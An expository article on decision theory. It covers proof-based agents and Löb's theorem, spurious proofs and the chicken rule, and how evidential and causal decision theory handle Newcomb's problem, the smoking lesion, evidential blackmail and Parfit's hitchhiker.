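# Agents that decide by proof, and problems that punish them for it

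## What a proof-based agent is, and the logic it needs

A proof-based agent is a computer program that chooses its action by searching for mathematical proofs about the outcomes of its actions. It looks for proofs of sentences such as "if this program returns action a, the outcome is worth u", and it returns the action with the highest u it has found. The idea belongs to decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. A small group of programmers and logicians developed it from 2010 onward, mostly on the web forum LessWrong and at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit. They wanted a theory of agents that others can predict or copy, and it had to be exact enough to prove theorems about. They also proved that such an agent can choose badly. Spurious proofs, which work only because the agent will not take the action they concern, can lead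 it to reject the better option. In a problem named Troll Bridge, the agent refuses to cross a bridge, even though crossing would be profitable, because of what it can prove about its own crossing.

A proof-based agent is deterministic, so every run of the same code ends in the same action. This makes it unclear what it means to ask what would have happened if the agent had taken a different action.

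This question doesn't arise in much of decision theory, which starts with a function from actions to outcomes and picks the action with the best outcome. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the obstacles to a theory of agents that are part of their own environment, compares this setup to a man playing a video game. He sits outside the game, and every button he might press has a definite result on the screen. An agent inside the world isn't given such a function, because there is only one world and the agent's choice is a fact about it. Probability doesn't easily solve the problem either. The usual formula for the expected result of an action divides by the probability of that action, so it is undefined when the agent is certain not to take the action and the probability is zero.

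### An agent inside a universe

The programmer Vladimir Slepnev made the question precise in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010), where he represented the world as one program and the agent as another program that the world calls. He credited the groundwork to Vladimir Nesov, Wei Dai and Eliezer Yudkowsky. In the notation of his follow-up, *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), the universe program U() returns a number, the utility, and the agent program A() returns an action. The empty brackets show that neither program takes any input. Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, concluded that U() is not a function of the action. Replacing each call to A() inside U() with the code of A() leaves a single calculation with a fixed answer.

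The agent has the source code of both programs, including its own. A program can obtain its own code by quining. It carries a template of its text with one gap, plus an instruction to fill the gap with a copy of the template, which produces the complete text. Two programs can refer to each other's code if each carries such a template for the pair.

Take a universe with two actions, 5 and 10, which stand for picking up a five-dollar or a ten-dollar bill:

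```
U():
    if A() = 10, return 10
    if A() = 5,  return 5
```

Slepnev's recipe for the agent has two steps:

1. Go through all proofs up to some fixed maximum length, and note every theorem of the form "A()=a implies U()=u".
2. Return the action a that goes with the largest u on the list.

Here the search quickly finds proofs of "A()=5 implies U()=5" and "A()=10 implies U()=10". Both follow from the code of U() alone. For example, if A() returns 10, the first test succeeds and U() returns 10. Having found both proofs, the agent returns 10, and so does U().

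In a case this simple, one could get the same result by replacing the call to A() with each action in turn and running U(). Proof search becomes useful when U() also contains a second program, written quite differently, that computes the same output as A(), such as a predictor's model of the agent. Replacing the visible calls to A() would leave that model unchanged, but a proof that the two programs always give the same output lets the agent account for how the prediction depends on its action. Nesov concluded that a problem should not come with a list of the places where the action makes a difference, and that the agent has to work them out from the code.

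### True conditionals and provable ones

The "implies" in these theorems is the material conditional of formal logic. "P implies Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. If P is false, the whole sentence is true whatever Q is, so "if 7 is even, the moon is made of cheese" is true. A theory that proves "not P" therefore also proves "P implies Q" for every Q. In the extreme case, which logicians call explosion, a theory proves a contradiction and with it every sentence in its language.

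The material conditional therefore seems poorly suited to describing actions an agent won't take. Because the agent above returns 10, "A()=5 implies U()=5" is true, but so are "A()=5 implies U()=0" and "A()=5 implies U()=1,000,000", so we can't pick out the sensible sentence by checking which one is true. A commenter on Slepnev's post gave the example of a universe that pays 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for any other action. If an adviser tells the agent that action 1 yields 1 and action 2 yields 5, the agent chooses 2, and both statements turn out to be true as material conditionals.

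So the agent relies on what it can prove, and this helps only if it cannot prove which of its actions it will not take. A formal theory of arithmetic can eventually prove this. Because the run of A() is finite, we can turn its record into a proof that A()=10, and hence that A() is not 5. But the record has to include the agent's whole search, so this proof is longer than any proof the search covers.

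There might be a shorter route to the same fact, but Slepnev argued that this does no harm in his set-up. Suppose the search found two different results for one action, "A()=5 implies U()=5" and "A()=5 implies U()=7". U() cannot be both, so A() is not 5, and by explosion A()=5 implies U()=1,000,000. If the length limit leaves room for these few extra lines, the agent finds that theorem too, and it returns 5 because no utility it has found for 10 is close to 1,000,000. But then A() is 5, and the theory has falsely proved that it is not. So if the theory proves only truths, the search finds only one result for each action. For the action the agent takes, that result is the real one, because taking the action makes the antecedent true.

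The argument depends on the agent also finding the straightforward theorems. If those have long proofs, or if the agent acts on the first proofs it finds, it can find a spurious proof first. Explaining how this happens requires some facts about what a theory can prove about its own proofs.

### Peano arithmetic and its proofs about proofs

The theory is nearly always Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard formal theory of the natural numbers. Its axioms specify how zero, "the next number", addition and multiplication behave. They also include induction, by which every number has a property if 0 has it and n+1 has it whenever n has it. There is one induction axiom for each property that a formula can express, so PA has infinitely many axioms. A machine can still check whether a given sentence is an axiom, and therefore whether a given list of sentences is a proof. "PA proves φ" means that there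 is a proof whose last line is φ.

Sentences in PA are only about numbers, but numbers can stand for other things. If we give each sentence, proof, program and record of a run its own code number, "this program returns 10" becomes a claim about arithmetic. If the program does return 10, a calculation in PA can confirm it.

A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true of the natural numbers. Every sound theory is consistent, because no contradiction is true, but a consistent theory can still prove falsehoods. Arguments about proof-based agents normally assume that PA is sound.

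Checking a proof is mechanical, so PA can express the relation "n is the code of a proof of φ" and calculate with it. □φ stands for the sentence "some number is the code of a proof of φ in PA". *A primer on provability logic*, which the MIRI researcher Benja Fallenstein wrote for people working on these agents, uses the box only in this sense. "PA proves φ" is a statement about PA, which we establish by producing a proof, whereas □φ is a sentence of arithmetic that PA itself can prove, refute or leave open. If ⊥ is a fixed falsehood such as 0=1, then □⊥ expresses that PA is inconsistent, and ¬□⊥ that it is consistent.

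Nearly everything that follows rests on three properties of the box, for any sentences φ and ψ:

- **P1.** If PA proves φ, then PA proves □φ.
- **P2.** PA proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- **P3.** PA proves □φ → □□φ.

P1 holds because a proof of φ has a code number, and PA can verify by calculation that this number codes a proof of φ. P2 holds because a proof of φ → ψ followed by a proof of φ becomes a proof of ψ when ψ is added as the last line. P3 is the argument for P1 carried out inside PA. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* omits this work, which it describes as tedious and about a dozen pages long.

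Another tool is the diagonal lemma, the arithmetical counterpart of quining. For any formula F(x) with one free variable, there is a sentence D such that PA proves D ↔ F(the code of D). The lemma guarantees that the two sides have the same truth value, which is enough for a proof, but not that they have the same meaning. For this reason, according to the entry on *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the common description of D as a sentence that ascribes F to itself should not be taken too seriously.

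### What PA cannot rule out

Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931) shows that if PA is consistent, it does not prove ¬□⊥, the sentence that expresses PA's consistency. The same holds for any consistent theory that has a mechanical test for its axioms and contains enough arithmetic, so moving to a stronger theory does not help. Given that PA is sound, it does not prove the false sentence □⊥ either, so it leaves its own consistency undecided.

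A model of PA is any collection of objects, with operations to serve as "next", addition and multiplication, in which all the axioms hold. The natural numbers are the standard model, but there are others. A sentence is a theorem of PA exactly when it holds in every model, so a sentence that PA can neither prove nor refute is true in some models and false in others. Since ¬□⊥ is not a theorem, □⊥ is true in some model of PA.

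Such a model contains the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, followed by further elements, each larger than every ordinary number. One of these satisfies the formula "x is the code of a proof of 0=1", and PA cannot rule it out. No ordinary number satisfies the formula, and PA proves this for each ordinary number individually. The extra element therefore doesn't correspond to any list of lines that someone could write down.

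The same fact gives an example of a theory that is consistent but not sound, namely PA with □⊥ added as an axiom. A contradiction in this theory would amount to a proof of ¬□⊥ in PA, so the theory is consistent, but it is not sound because the new axiom is false.

If the code of U() contains a branch that runs only if PA is inconsistent, an agent that reasons in PA cannot prove that the program never enters that branch, although we can see that it never does. The punishment in Troll Bridge is in such a branch.

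### Löb's theorem

Anyone who trusts PA believes, for each φ, that if PA proves φ then φ is true. One might expect PA to prove all these sentences □φ → φ itself. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked about a related case, a sentence H for which PA proves H ↔ □H, and which thus in a manner of speaking asserts its own provability. Is H provable? Martin Löb's answer, as the encyclopedia's *Provability Logic* entry recounts, came three years later and covered far more than H:

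> **Löb's theorem.** If PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

Henkin's sentence H is therefore provable, since PA proves □H → H. PA proves □φ → φ only when it also proves φ, which makes the conditional trivial. For any other sentence, we can accept that it is true if PA proves it, but PA cannot prove this implication.

In the introduction that MIRI's *New report* (2015) reproduces, Patrick LaVictoire says that a theorem from the 1950s matters to people who design agents because it shows the simplest form of the self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe.

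The proof of Löb's theorem resembles Curry's paradox. Let S be the sentence "if S is true, then Santa Claus exists". Assume that S is true. Then the condition in S is met, so Santa Claus exists. This shows that if S is true, then Santa Claus exists, which is S itself. So S is true, and therefore Santa Claus exists. This argument cannot be carried out in PA because PA's language cannot express "is true". It can express "is provable", which Löb used instead.

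Suppose, then, that PA proves □φ → φ. By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence S such that PA proves S ↔ (□S → φ). Each of the following lines is a theorem of PA:

1. S → (□S → φ), one half of the equivalence.
2. □(S → (□S → φ)), from line 1 by P1.
3. □S → □(□S → φ), from line 2 by P2.
4. □S → (□□S → □φ), from line 3 by P2 again.
5. □S → □□S, by P3.
6. □S → □φ, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □S → φ, from line 6 and the supposition □φ → φ.
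8. S, from line 7 and the other half of the equivalence.
9. □S, from line 8 by P1.
10. φ, from lines 7 and 9.

The supposition enters once, at line 7. Up to line 6 the derivation works for any φ whatever.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem. If PA proved ¬□⊥, it would also prove the equivalent sentence □⊥ → ⊥. By Löb's theorem, it would then prove ⊥ and so be inconsistent.

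Löb's theorem lets us show that PA proves φ by assuming □φ and deriving φ from it within PA. PA also proves a formalized version, □(□φ → φ) → □φ, which is the form in which Demski and Garrabrant state the theorem.

### Programs that search for proofs about themselves

Suppose a program searches through all proofs in PA, without limit, for a proof that the program itself returns 1, and returns 1 if it finds one. Two outcomes seem to fit the code equally well. Either such a proof exists, and the program finds it and returns 1, or no such proof exists, and the program searches forever.

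Löb's theorem implies that the program returns 1. Let φ be the sentence "the program returns 1". PA proves □φ → φ from the code alone, because if a proof of φ exists, the search will reach it and the program will then return 1. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves φ, so the search finds a proof.

In *AI cooperation in practice*, Slepnev, posting as Cousin it, worked through a version that always halts. His program searches proofs up to a fixed length for one showing that the program itself returns 1, then 2, then 3. It returns the first number for which it finds a proof, or 0 if all three searches fail. If the length limit is large enough, the program returns 1, by a proof that follows Löb's steps but also keeps track of how long each proof is. It returns 1 only because it tries 1 first, so if 1 and 2 were swapped in the code, it would return 2 by the same reasoning. The sentence "the program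 returns 1" is true because the program acts on proofs of it, and an agent can make a sentence true in the same way even when the result is bad for the agent.

Reversing the rule gives a stranger result. Suppose the program searches without limit for a proof that it does *not* return 1, and returns 1 if it finds one. Write N for "this program returns 1", so that PA proves N ↔ □¬N. If N holds, then PA proves ¬N. By P3, PA also proves □¬N, which is equivalent to N, so PA proves both N and ¬N and is inconsistent. Conversely, if PA is inconsistent, it proves everything, including ¬N, and the program returns 1. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves N ↔ □⊥. Since PA is consistent, the program never returns anything. But PA cannot prove that the program never returns 1, because that would prove PA's own consistency, and in the models where □⊥ holds the program does return 1. The chicken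 rule, which makes an agent immediately take any action it has proved it will not take, relies on the same effect to keep an action from being provably impossible.

The sentence N was defined in terms of itself but turned out to be equivalent to □⊥, which doesn't mention N. Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin proved in 1975 that the same is possible for any definition built from the box and the ordinary connectives, provided that the self-reference occurs only inside boxes. Every such definition has a solution free of self-reference, and any two solutions are provably equivalent. Their result belongs to provability logic, called GL after Gödel and Löb, which adds the box to ordinary propositional logic and takes □(□φ → φ) → □φ as its characteristic axiom. Robert Solovay showed in 1976 that the theorems of GL are exactly the general laws of provability in PA that can be written in this notation.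 Unlike PA, GL has a mechanical test for whether a sentence is a theorem. Fallenstein's primer mentions a computer program that uses these methods to work out what two proof-searching agents do when they face each other.

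## Newcomb's problem and two ways of supposing an action, from 1969

Evidential and causal decision theory differ in what an agent should suppose when it weighs an action. An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the action with the highest expected utility given that it takes that action. An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) holds fixed everything that the action does not affect. The two theories usually agree, because most actions are evidence only of what they cause. Newcomb's problem is the standard case in which they disagree. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969) introduced it to philosophy.

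An agent faces two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. Earlier, a very reliable predictor put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left the box empty. The agent knows all this, and nothing it does now can change what the boxes hold.

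| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In each column, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. Yet nearly everyone who takes one box leaves with $1,000,000, and nearly everyone who takes both leaves with $1,000. Nozick remarked that almost everyone finds the right choice obvious, but that they split about evenly on which it is. Professional philosophers were still divided in 2020, when 39.0% favoured two boxes and 31.2% one in a survey cited by the Wikipedia article *Newcomb's problem*.

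### Conditioning on the action

EDT values an action A by averaging over the possible states of the world S, with each state weighted by its probability given that the agent takes A:

> EU(A) = Σ P(S | A) · u(A, S)

Here u(A, S) is the utility of doing A in state S, and P(S | A) is P(S and A) divided by P(A). In Newcomb's problem the two states are "the million is there" and "it is not". Suppose that the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make, and count utility in dollars:

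- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

So an evidential agent takes one box, and it would do the same with a much less accurate predictor. If the predictor is right with probability R, one box is worth 1,000,000R and both are worth 1,001,000 − 1,000,000R, so one box is worth more whenever R exceeds 0.5005.

### Varying only what the action causes

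Robert Stalnaker suggested the causal alternative in a 1972 letter to David Lewis, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* entry recounts. Gibbard and Harper, in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, first published in 1978, worked it out. They replaced the conditional probability with the probability of a counterfactual:

> EU(A) = Σ P(A > S) · u(A, S)

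"A > S" stands for "if the agent were to do A, S would hold". On Stalnaker's analysis, this is true if S holds in the possible world most similar to ours in which the agent does A.

Which counterfactuals are true then depends on what "most similar" means. McNamara borrows an example from Frank Jackson in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*. Fred stands at the edge of a high roof and then steps back. One onlooker says that if Fred had jumped, he would have died. Another objects that Fred isn't suicidal and would have jumped only if there had been a net, so he would have lived. The second onlooker supposes a different past to explain the jump, which Lewis called backtracking. CDT uses only counterfactuals like the first onlooker's, which keep the past as it was. "If I took one box, the predictor would have foreseen it" is a backtracking counterfactual, so a causal agent ignores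 it.

The probability that the million is there is therefore some number p, the same for both actions:

- One box: p × $1,000,000.
- Both boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

Taking both boxes is worth exactly $1,000 more than taking one for every p, even though the agent's estimate of p may well depend on how it expects to choose. With this predictor, the estimate is 0.99 for an agent sure of taking one box and 0.01 for an agent sure of taking both.

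Lewis reached the same result in 1981 without counterfactuals in the formula. He averaged over "dependency hypotheses" K, each a full account of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what it does:

> EU(A) = Σ P(K) · u(A, K)

In Newcomb's problem, either the million is there whatever I do, or it is missing whatever I do. The probabilities of these two possibilities are not conditional on my action.

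The computer scientist Judea Pearl provided a third form, which is now the usual one in statistics. It starts from a causal graph, a diagram with a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effects. To suppose an action a, one deletes the arrows into the action's node, sets the node to a, and recalculates the variables downstream. The notation for this intervention is do(a). *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) uses it to compare an evidential agent, which maximizes E(U | a), its expected utility given that it does a, with a causal agent, which maximizes E(U | do(a)). In a graph of Newcomb's problem, the agent's character has one arrow to the prediction and another to the choice. Learning the choice therefore gives evidence about the character and so about the prediction, but setting the choice by intervention cuts the arrow from the character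 and leaves the prediction unchanged.

### The smoking lesion

EDT looks better than CDT to many people who meet Newcomb's problem first, but the smoking lesion tends to reverse that impression. Suppose smoking does no harm, but a genetic lesion both inclines people to smoke and causes cancer. Smokers then get cancer more often than others because of what statisticians call confounding, although no one could avoid cancer by quitting.

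In an invented population of 1,000 people, 500 have the lesion. Of these, 400 smoke, as do 100 of the other 500. Half of the people with the lesion get cancer, and so do a tenth of those without it, whether they smoke or not. As a result, 42% of smokers and 18% of non-smokers get cancer. If smoking has a value of 10 and cancer a value of −100, conditioning on the action gives −32 for smoking and −18 for abstaining, so an evidential agent who knows only these figures abstains. Under an intervention, the risk of cancer is 30% either way, which gives −20 for smoking and −30 for abstaining, so a causal agent smokes. Most people side with the causal agent here, since abstaining gives up a pleasure without preventing cancer.

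Ellery Eells answered in the early 1980s that a self-aware evidential agent would smoke too. The lesion can influence a deliberate choice only through the agent's desires, and the agent can notice these. If it feels a craving for a cigarette, the "tickle" that gave the defence its name, that craving is already evidence about the lesion. Among people with the same craving, those who smoke are no more likely to have the lesion than those who don't, so P(cancer | smoking) and P(cancer | not smoking) become equal once the agent takes the craving into account. Eells reasoned the same way about Newcomb's problem. The agent's beliefs and desires cause both the choice and the prediction, and if the agent knows them, the choice is no further evidence about the box. An evidential agent then takes both boxes, which is a problem for people who favoured EDT because they expected its agents to get the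 million.

The main reply is that the defence needs more self-knowledge than agents can be sure to have. Lewis objected that some people don't know their own desires, or don't act on them, and that a theory of rational choice should advise them correctly too. Paul Horwich added that an agent might know its desires perfectly but not the mechanism that turns them into a choice, in which case the choice remains informative. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, objects instead that, from the causal theorist's point of view, holding the craving fixed is just conditioning on a confounding variable, so EDT gets the right answer by imitating CDT.

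Eells later modelled deliberation as a process in time, during which the agent learns about its own inclinations. In 2023 Simon Huttegger developed this approach to reconciling EDT with CDT in Newcomb's problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he noted that the reconciliation depends on assumptions that don't hold in every case, and that the theories may still disagree when the predictor knows more about the agent's decision-making than the agent does. A predictor that has already run a program to the end has this advantage over the program while the program is still computing.

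### Evidential blackmail

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a case that Eells's defence doesn't cover. An artificial agent trades on the stock market. It assigns a probability of 0.4% to a scandal at a company it has invested in, which would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who has the agent's source code and can predict it perfectly, finds out whether the scandal is real. The researcher then sends the agent a message asking for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. The researcher explains this procedure in the message but doesn't reveal which situation holds.

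| | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that pays on request | message, loses $100 million | no message, loses $150 million |
| Agent that refuses | no message, loses nothing | message, loses $150 million |

When the message arrives, only the top left and bottom right cells remain possible. If the agent pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million. If it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. So an evidential agent pays. Because the researcher can predict this, the message comes in the 99.6% of cases where nothing was wrong, and the agent's expected loss across all cases is $100.2 million, compared with $0.6 million for an agent that refuses. A causal agent refuses because, whatever probability it gives to the scandal, paying costs $100 million and doesn't affect whether there is one.

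Knowing its own desires doesn't help the agent, because the link between the scandal and the payment comes from the researcher's rule for sending messages, not from a common cause that the agent could detect in itself.

Not everyone accepts that paying is a mistake. The forum post *FDT in an evolutionary environment* has a version of the problem with termites, a $1,000 demand and $1,000,000 of damage. In the discussion of the post, one reader argues that the letter has eliminated two of the four possibilities and that paying is plainly better in the remaining two. Another compares the rows of the table and finds that being a payer never helps when there are termites and costs money when there are none. Comparing rows before any letter has come is already a form of policy selection, in which an agent chooses a whole plan before seeing its evidence, though the causal agent can refuse to pay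 without using that idea.

Lewis described EDT's fault as an irrational policy of managing the news. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) agree, but they think Newcomb's problem is the wrong example and offer a new case instead. Other theories also recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem, and whatever is wrong with those theories, it isn't that they manage the news.

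### "Why ain'cha rich?"

The evidential agent ends up poorer than the causal agent in the blackmail case but richer in Newcomb's problem. One-boxers use the Newcomb result to argue for their choice, asking why two-boxers aren't rich if taking both boxes is so clever. Arif Ahmed and Huw Price, in *Arntzenius on 'Why ain'cha rich?'* (2012), call this the best-known argument for EDT. In their version, everyone can see beforehand that one-boxers do better on average, so CDT commits its followers to a foreseeably worse option.

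Lewis replied in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that two-boxers never had a chance at the million. The opaque box was already empty when they chose, so they took all the money there was. He argued that the predictor had reserved the million for people who choose irrationally, and that rewarding an irrational choice doesn't make it rational.

*Riches and Rationality* (Gallow 2019) presents the dispute as a conversation between Erica, who takes one box, and Chloe, who takes two. Chloe reminds Erica of Fred, another contestant in an earlier round with two transparent cups. The right cup always held $10, and the left held $100 if the predictor expected the contestant to leave the $10 behind. Fred saw $100 on the left, took it and left the $10. Erica's left cup was empty, and she went home with less than Fred, but she doesn't think he was right to leave the $10. Erica replies that she and Fred faced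 different choices because they saw different things in the cups, whereas she and Chloe had exactly the same information about the boxes. Chloe replies that their situations differed too, because Erica had a million dollars in front of her and Chloe did not.

So Erica and Chloe disagree about when it is fair to compare two people's winnings. Erica thinks it is fair if the two have the same evidence and options. Chloe thinks they must also have the same amounts of money available to them. Wells defends Chloe's requirement in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* by distinguishing what people gain because of their opportunities from what they gain because of their decisions.

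Lewis thought that the argument ended in a standoff. Two-boxers want their opponents to admit that a predictor could reward *any* kind of irrationality, including the kind that EDT condemns. But suppose a predictor announces that it will leave a million for whoever makes the choice that is irrational by EDT's standard. If the agent believes the announcement, that choice becomes good evidence of a million, so EDT counts it as rational, which contradicts the supposition that it is irrational. An evidentialist can therefore consistently deny that foreseeable riches ever go to the irrational, while a causal theorist can consistently say that they sometimes do. Adam Bales's *Richness and rationality* also concludes that the argument doesn't settle the matter.

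Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, goes further and describes a game in which EDT is the theory that foreseeably earns less. A fair coin lands and only the player sees it. The player announces "Up" or "Down". A demon that has already predicted the player's plan for both results of the coin hears the announcement and guesses how the coin fell. The player receives:

| Coin and announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
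|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, everyone announces Up. After tails, an evidential player reasons that announcing Down is a sign that the demon foresaw it and so can tell from the announcement that the coin landed tails. The demon then guesses tails, and the player gets 44. Announcing Up is a sign that the demon expected Up after both heads and tails, learned nothing and guessed at random, which is worth 34 on average. So the player announces Down. But this plan also lets the demon recognize heads, where the player then gets only 40, so the average over the coin is 42. A player who always announces Up, as Gallow's version of CDT recommends, leaves the demon guessing and averages 127, mostly because of the 400 payoff.

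Weatherson concludes that evidentialists can't coherently use the riches argument, because it counts against their own theory in other games. He doesn't offer the game as a refutation of EDT. The wealth comparison measures which theory it would have been best to adopt at the start, and neither EDT nor Gallow's theory chooses by that standard once the coin has landed. Weatherson leaves open whether theories that do choose by that standard may use the argument.

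### A realistic predictor and a bet on the laws of nature

*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, August 2026) defends CDT and argues that the debate has lasted so long because philosophers leave the predictor mysterious. A predictor only slightly better than chance is enough to make the two theories disagree, and one could build such a predictor today from statistical patterns in people's age, education and history. Neal expects that once people picture this procedure, they will agree that they should take both boxes, because their choice can't affect what a statistician put there an hour earlier.

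Neal argues that near-perfect prediction of human choices would require simulating people's thoughts, and that on a functionalist view, which ties consciousness to how a system works rather than what it is made of, the simulation would itself be conscious. The person deciding then can't tell whether she is the participant or the simulation. If she is the simulation, her choice to take one box causes the predictor to put the million in it. Because she might be the simulation, CDT itself recommends taking one box.

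This is an attractive explanation of why both intuitions are so strong, but it applies less widely when the agent is a program, a case that Neal excludes from the standard problem. A predictor could prove what a program will return without running it step by step, and then there would be no simulated chooser that the agent might be.

The most troublesome recent cases for CDT come from determinism. In Ahmed's "Betting on the Laws", which McNamara discusses, L is the proposition that certain deterministic laws hold without exception, and you are almost certain that L is true. One bet pays $1 if L is true, and the other pays $1 if L is false. You should obviously take the first, and EDT recommends it, since L remains almost certain given either choice. But suppose that L is true and you take the first bet. The past and the laws together determined that choice. Lewis's counterfactuals keep the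 past fixed, so if you had taken the second bet, some law would have failed. L would then have been false, and the second bet would have paid. By this reasoning the second bet would win whenever the first does, so its expected utility is at least as high, and CDT permits you to bet against something you are nearly sure of.

In *Decision, causality, and predetermination* (2023), Boris Kment accepts that Ahmed's examples support EDT just as Newcomb's problem supports CDT, and he proposes a third theory to fit both. McNamara defends CDT by making its counterfactuals sensitive to context, so that the agent doesn't always have to suppose a broken law. The difficulty is worse for a deterministic program, because a different output from the same code would violate arithmetic, which holds in every possible world.

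### When the action has probability zero

EDT also has a technical fault, separate from its handling of Newcomb's problem and blackmail. It calculates an action's expected utility by dividing by the action's probability, so if the agent is certain that it won't do A, the expected utility of A is undefined.

Soares and Fallenstein point out that this is the normal situation for a deterministic agent with an accurate enough description of itself and its surroundings. The description determines which action the agent takes, so every other action has probability zero. EDT can then evaluate only the action the agent will take.

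In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares consider Eve, an evidential agent in Newcomb's problem. If Eve is certain in advance that she will take one box, she can't condition on taking two, so one-boxing is the only action she can assign a value to, and she takes one box. If she is certain that she will take two, she takes two for the same reason. Her certainty is correct in both cases, so experience won't change it. Wolfgang Spohn had noted in 1977 that sufficiently extreme prior probabilities can make such an agent do anything, whatever it knows about the world. Demski and Garrabrant likewise observe that the agent can't escape the error by learning or thinking more.

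Philosophers have mostly answered that a deliberating agent isn't certain of its choice. Lewis discussed the zero-probability case at the end of his 1981 paper and held that anyone still deliberating must lack some self-knowledge, for instance about which standard of rationality she will follow. Isaac Levi argued that an agent shouldn't assign probabilities to its own actions at all while it deliberates. These are plausible descriptions of people, but a program that has its own source code and reasons well will be uncertain about its output only if its designer arranges it, as Slepnev did by limiting the length of the proofs his agent could search.

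*Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020) proposes that whoever evaluates a decision should give every possible action a probability above zero, because a machine may change slightly between inspection and action and nobody can be entirely sure what it will do. Every conditional probability then exists, but it may be the wrong quantity for judging an action. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that is almost certain to take an inferior action and would take the best one only if cosmic rays struck its hardware. Given that it takes the best action, it has probably been damaged and would pay a lot to have itself reset. The best action therefore looks bad, because the agent is judging it by the circumstances that would *in fact* lead to it rather than by what it would achieve.

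CDT has no such denominator, so P(A > S), P(K) and do(a) can all have definite values for an action of probability zero. The causal agent instead needs a graph in which its action is a single node that can be set at will, and Soares and Fallenstein doubt that such a graph can represent a program faithfully. Their example is a prisoner's dilemma between two identical deterministic agents. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. A causal agent assigns some fixed probability p to the other's cooperation. It computes an expected payoff of 2p for cooperating and 2p + 1 for defecting, so it defects. But the two programs are identical, so one can't defect while the other cooperates. The agent's calculation includes that impossible case because the intervention changes only one copy's output.

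Proofs can capture this link between the copies, since "both programs return the same action" is a theorem. But actions the agent won't take are still a problem. Conditional probability gives no value for such an action. With the material conditional, once PA proves that the agent won't take the action, it also proves "if the agent takes this action, the value is v" for every v.

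## Parfit's hitchhiker and choosing a policy, from 1984

An evidential agent gets the million in Newcomb's problem because it chooses without seeing what is in the opaque box. In Parfit's hitchhiker, the agent chooses after learning what the predictor did, and evidential and causal agents both do badly.

The case comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit's car breaks down at midnight in a desert. He stops the only other driver, a stranger, and offers a great reward for a ride home. He can't pay until they arrive, so he has to promise. But he never does what he believes will be worse for him, and he can't lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. Once he is home, paying would be worse for him, so he knows he would break the promise. The stranger can tell, and Parfit spends the night in the desert. He can't solve the problem by deciding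 in the desert that he will pay, because, Parfit argues, nobody can decide to do what they know they will not do.

Nobody dies in Parfit's version. According to the Alignment Forum's entry *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, Yudkowsky later retold it with a traveller who is running out of water and a selfish driver who is expert at reading faces. The figures used here come from *Functional Decision Theory*: the driver wants $1,000 from a cash machine in town, being left in the desert is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and the driver is 99% accurate.

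### Why both agents refuse

Suppose that the driver predicts whether the traveller will pay in town, and gives the ride only if the prediction is yes.

| | Driver predicts payment | Driver predicts refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Traveller who would pay | rescue, loses $1,000 | no rescue, loses $1,000,000 |
| Traveller who would refuse | rescue, loses nothing | no rescue, loses $1,000,000 |

A causal agent that has reached town can't affect the rescue any more, so it keeps the $1,000. An evidential agent conditions on everything it knows, including that it is in town, where paying would lose it $1,000 and refusing would lose it nothing. Refusing is evidence that the driver made a mistake, but no longer evidence about whether the rescue happened, so the agent refuses too. Both agents can foresee this in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves them behind.

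On average, across the driver's correct and mistaken predictions, a traveller who would refuse to pay loses 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while one who would pay loses 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990.

The evidential agent fails here for a different reason than the causal agent does in Newcomb's problem. It conditions on being in town as well as on its action, although whether it gets to town depends on what it would do there. Conditioning on the action alone works well enough as long as the agent hasn't seen the outcome of the prediction. The evidential agent fails in the same way when both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent. *Functional Decision Theory* takes this variant from Gary Drescher and treats it as equivalent to the hitchhiker. An evidential agent that sees the million takes both boxes, so the predictor rarely puts the million there. The agent would therefore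 pay beforehand to be blindfolded, although economists usually assume that a rational agent never expects to lose by learning something for free.

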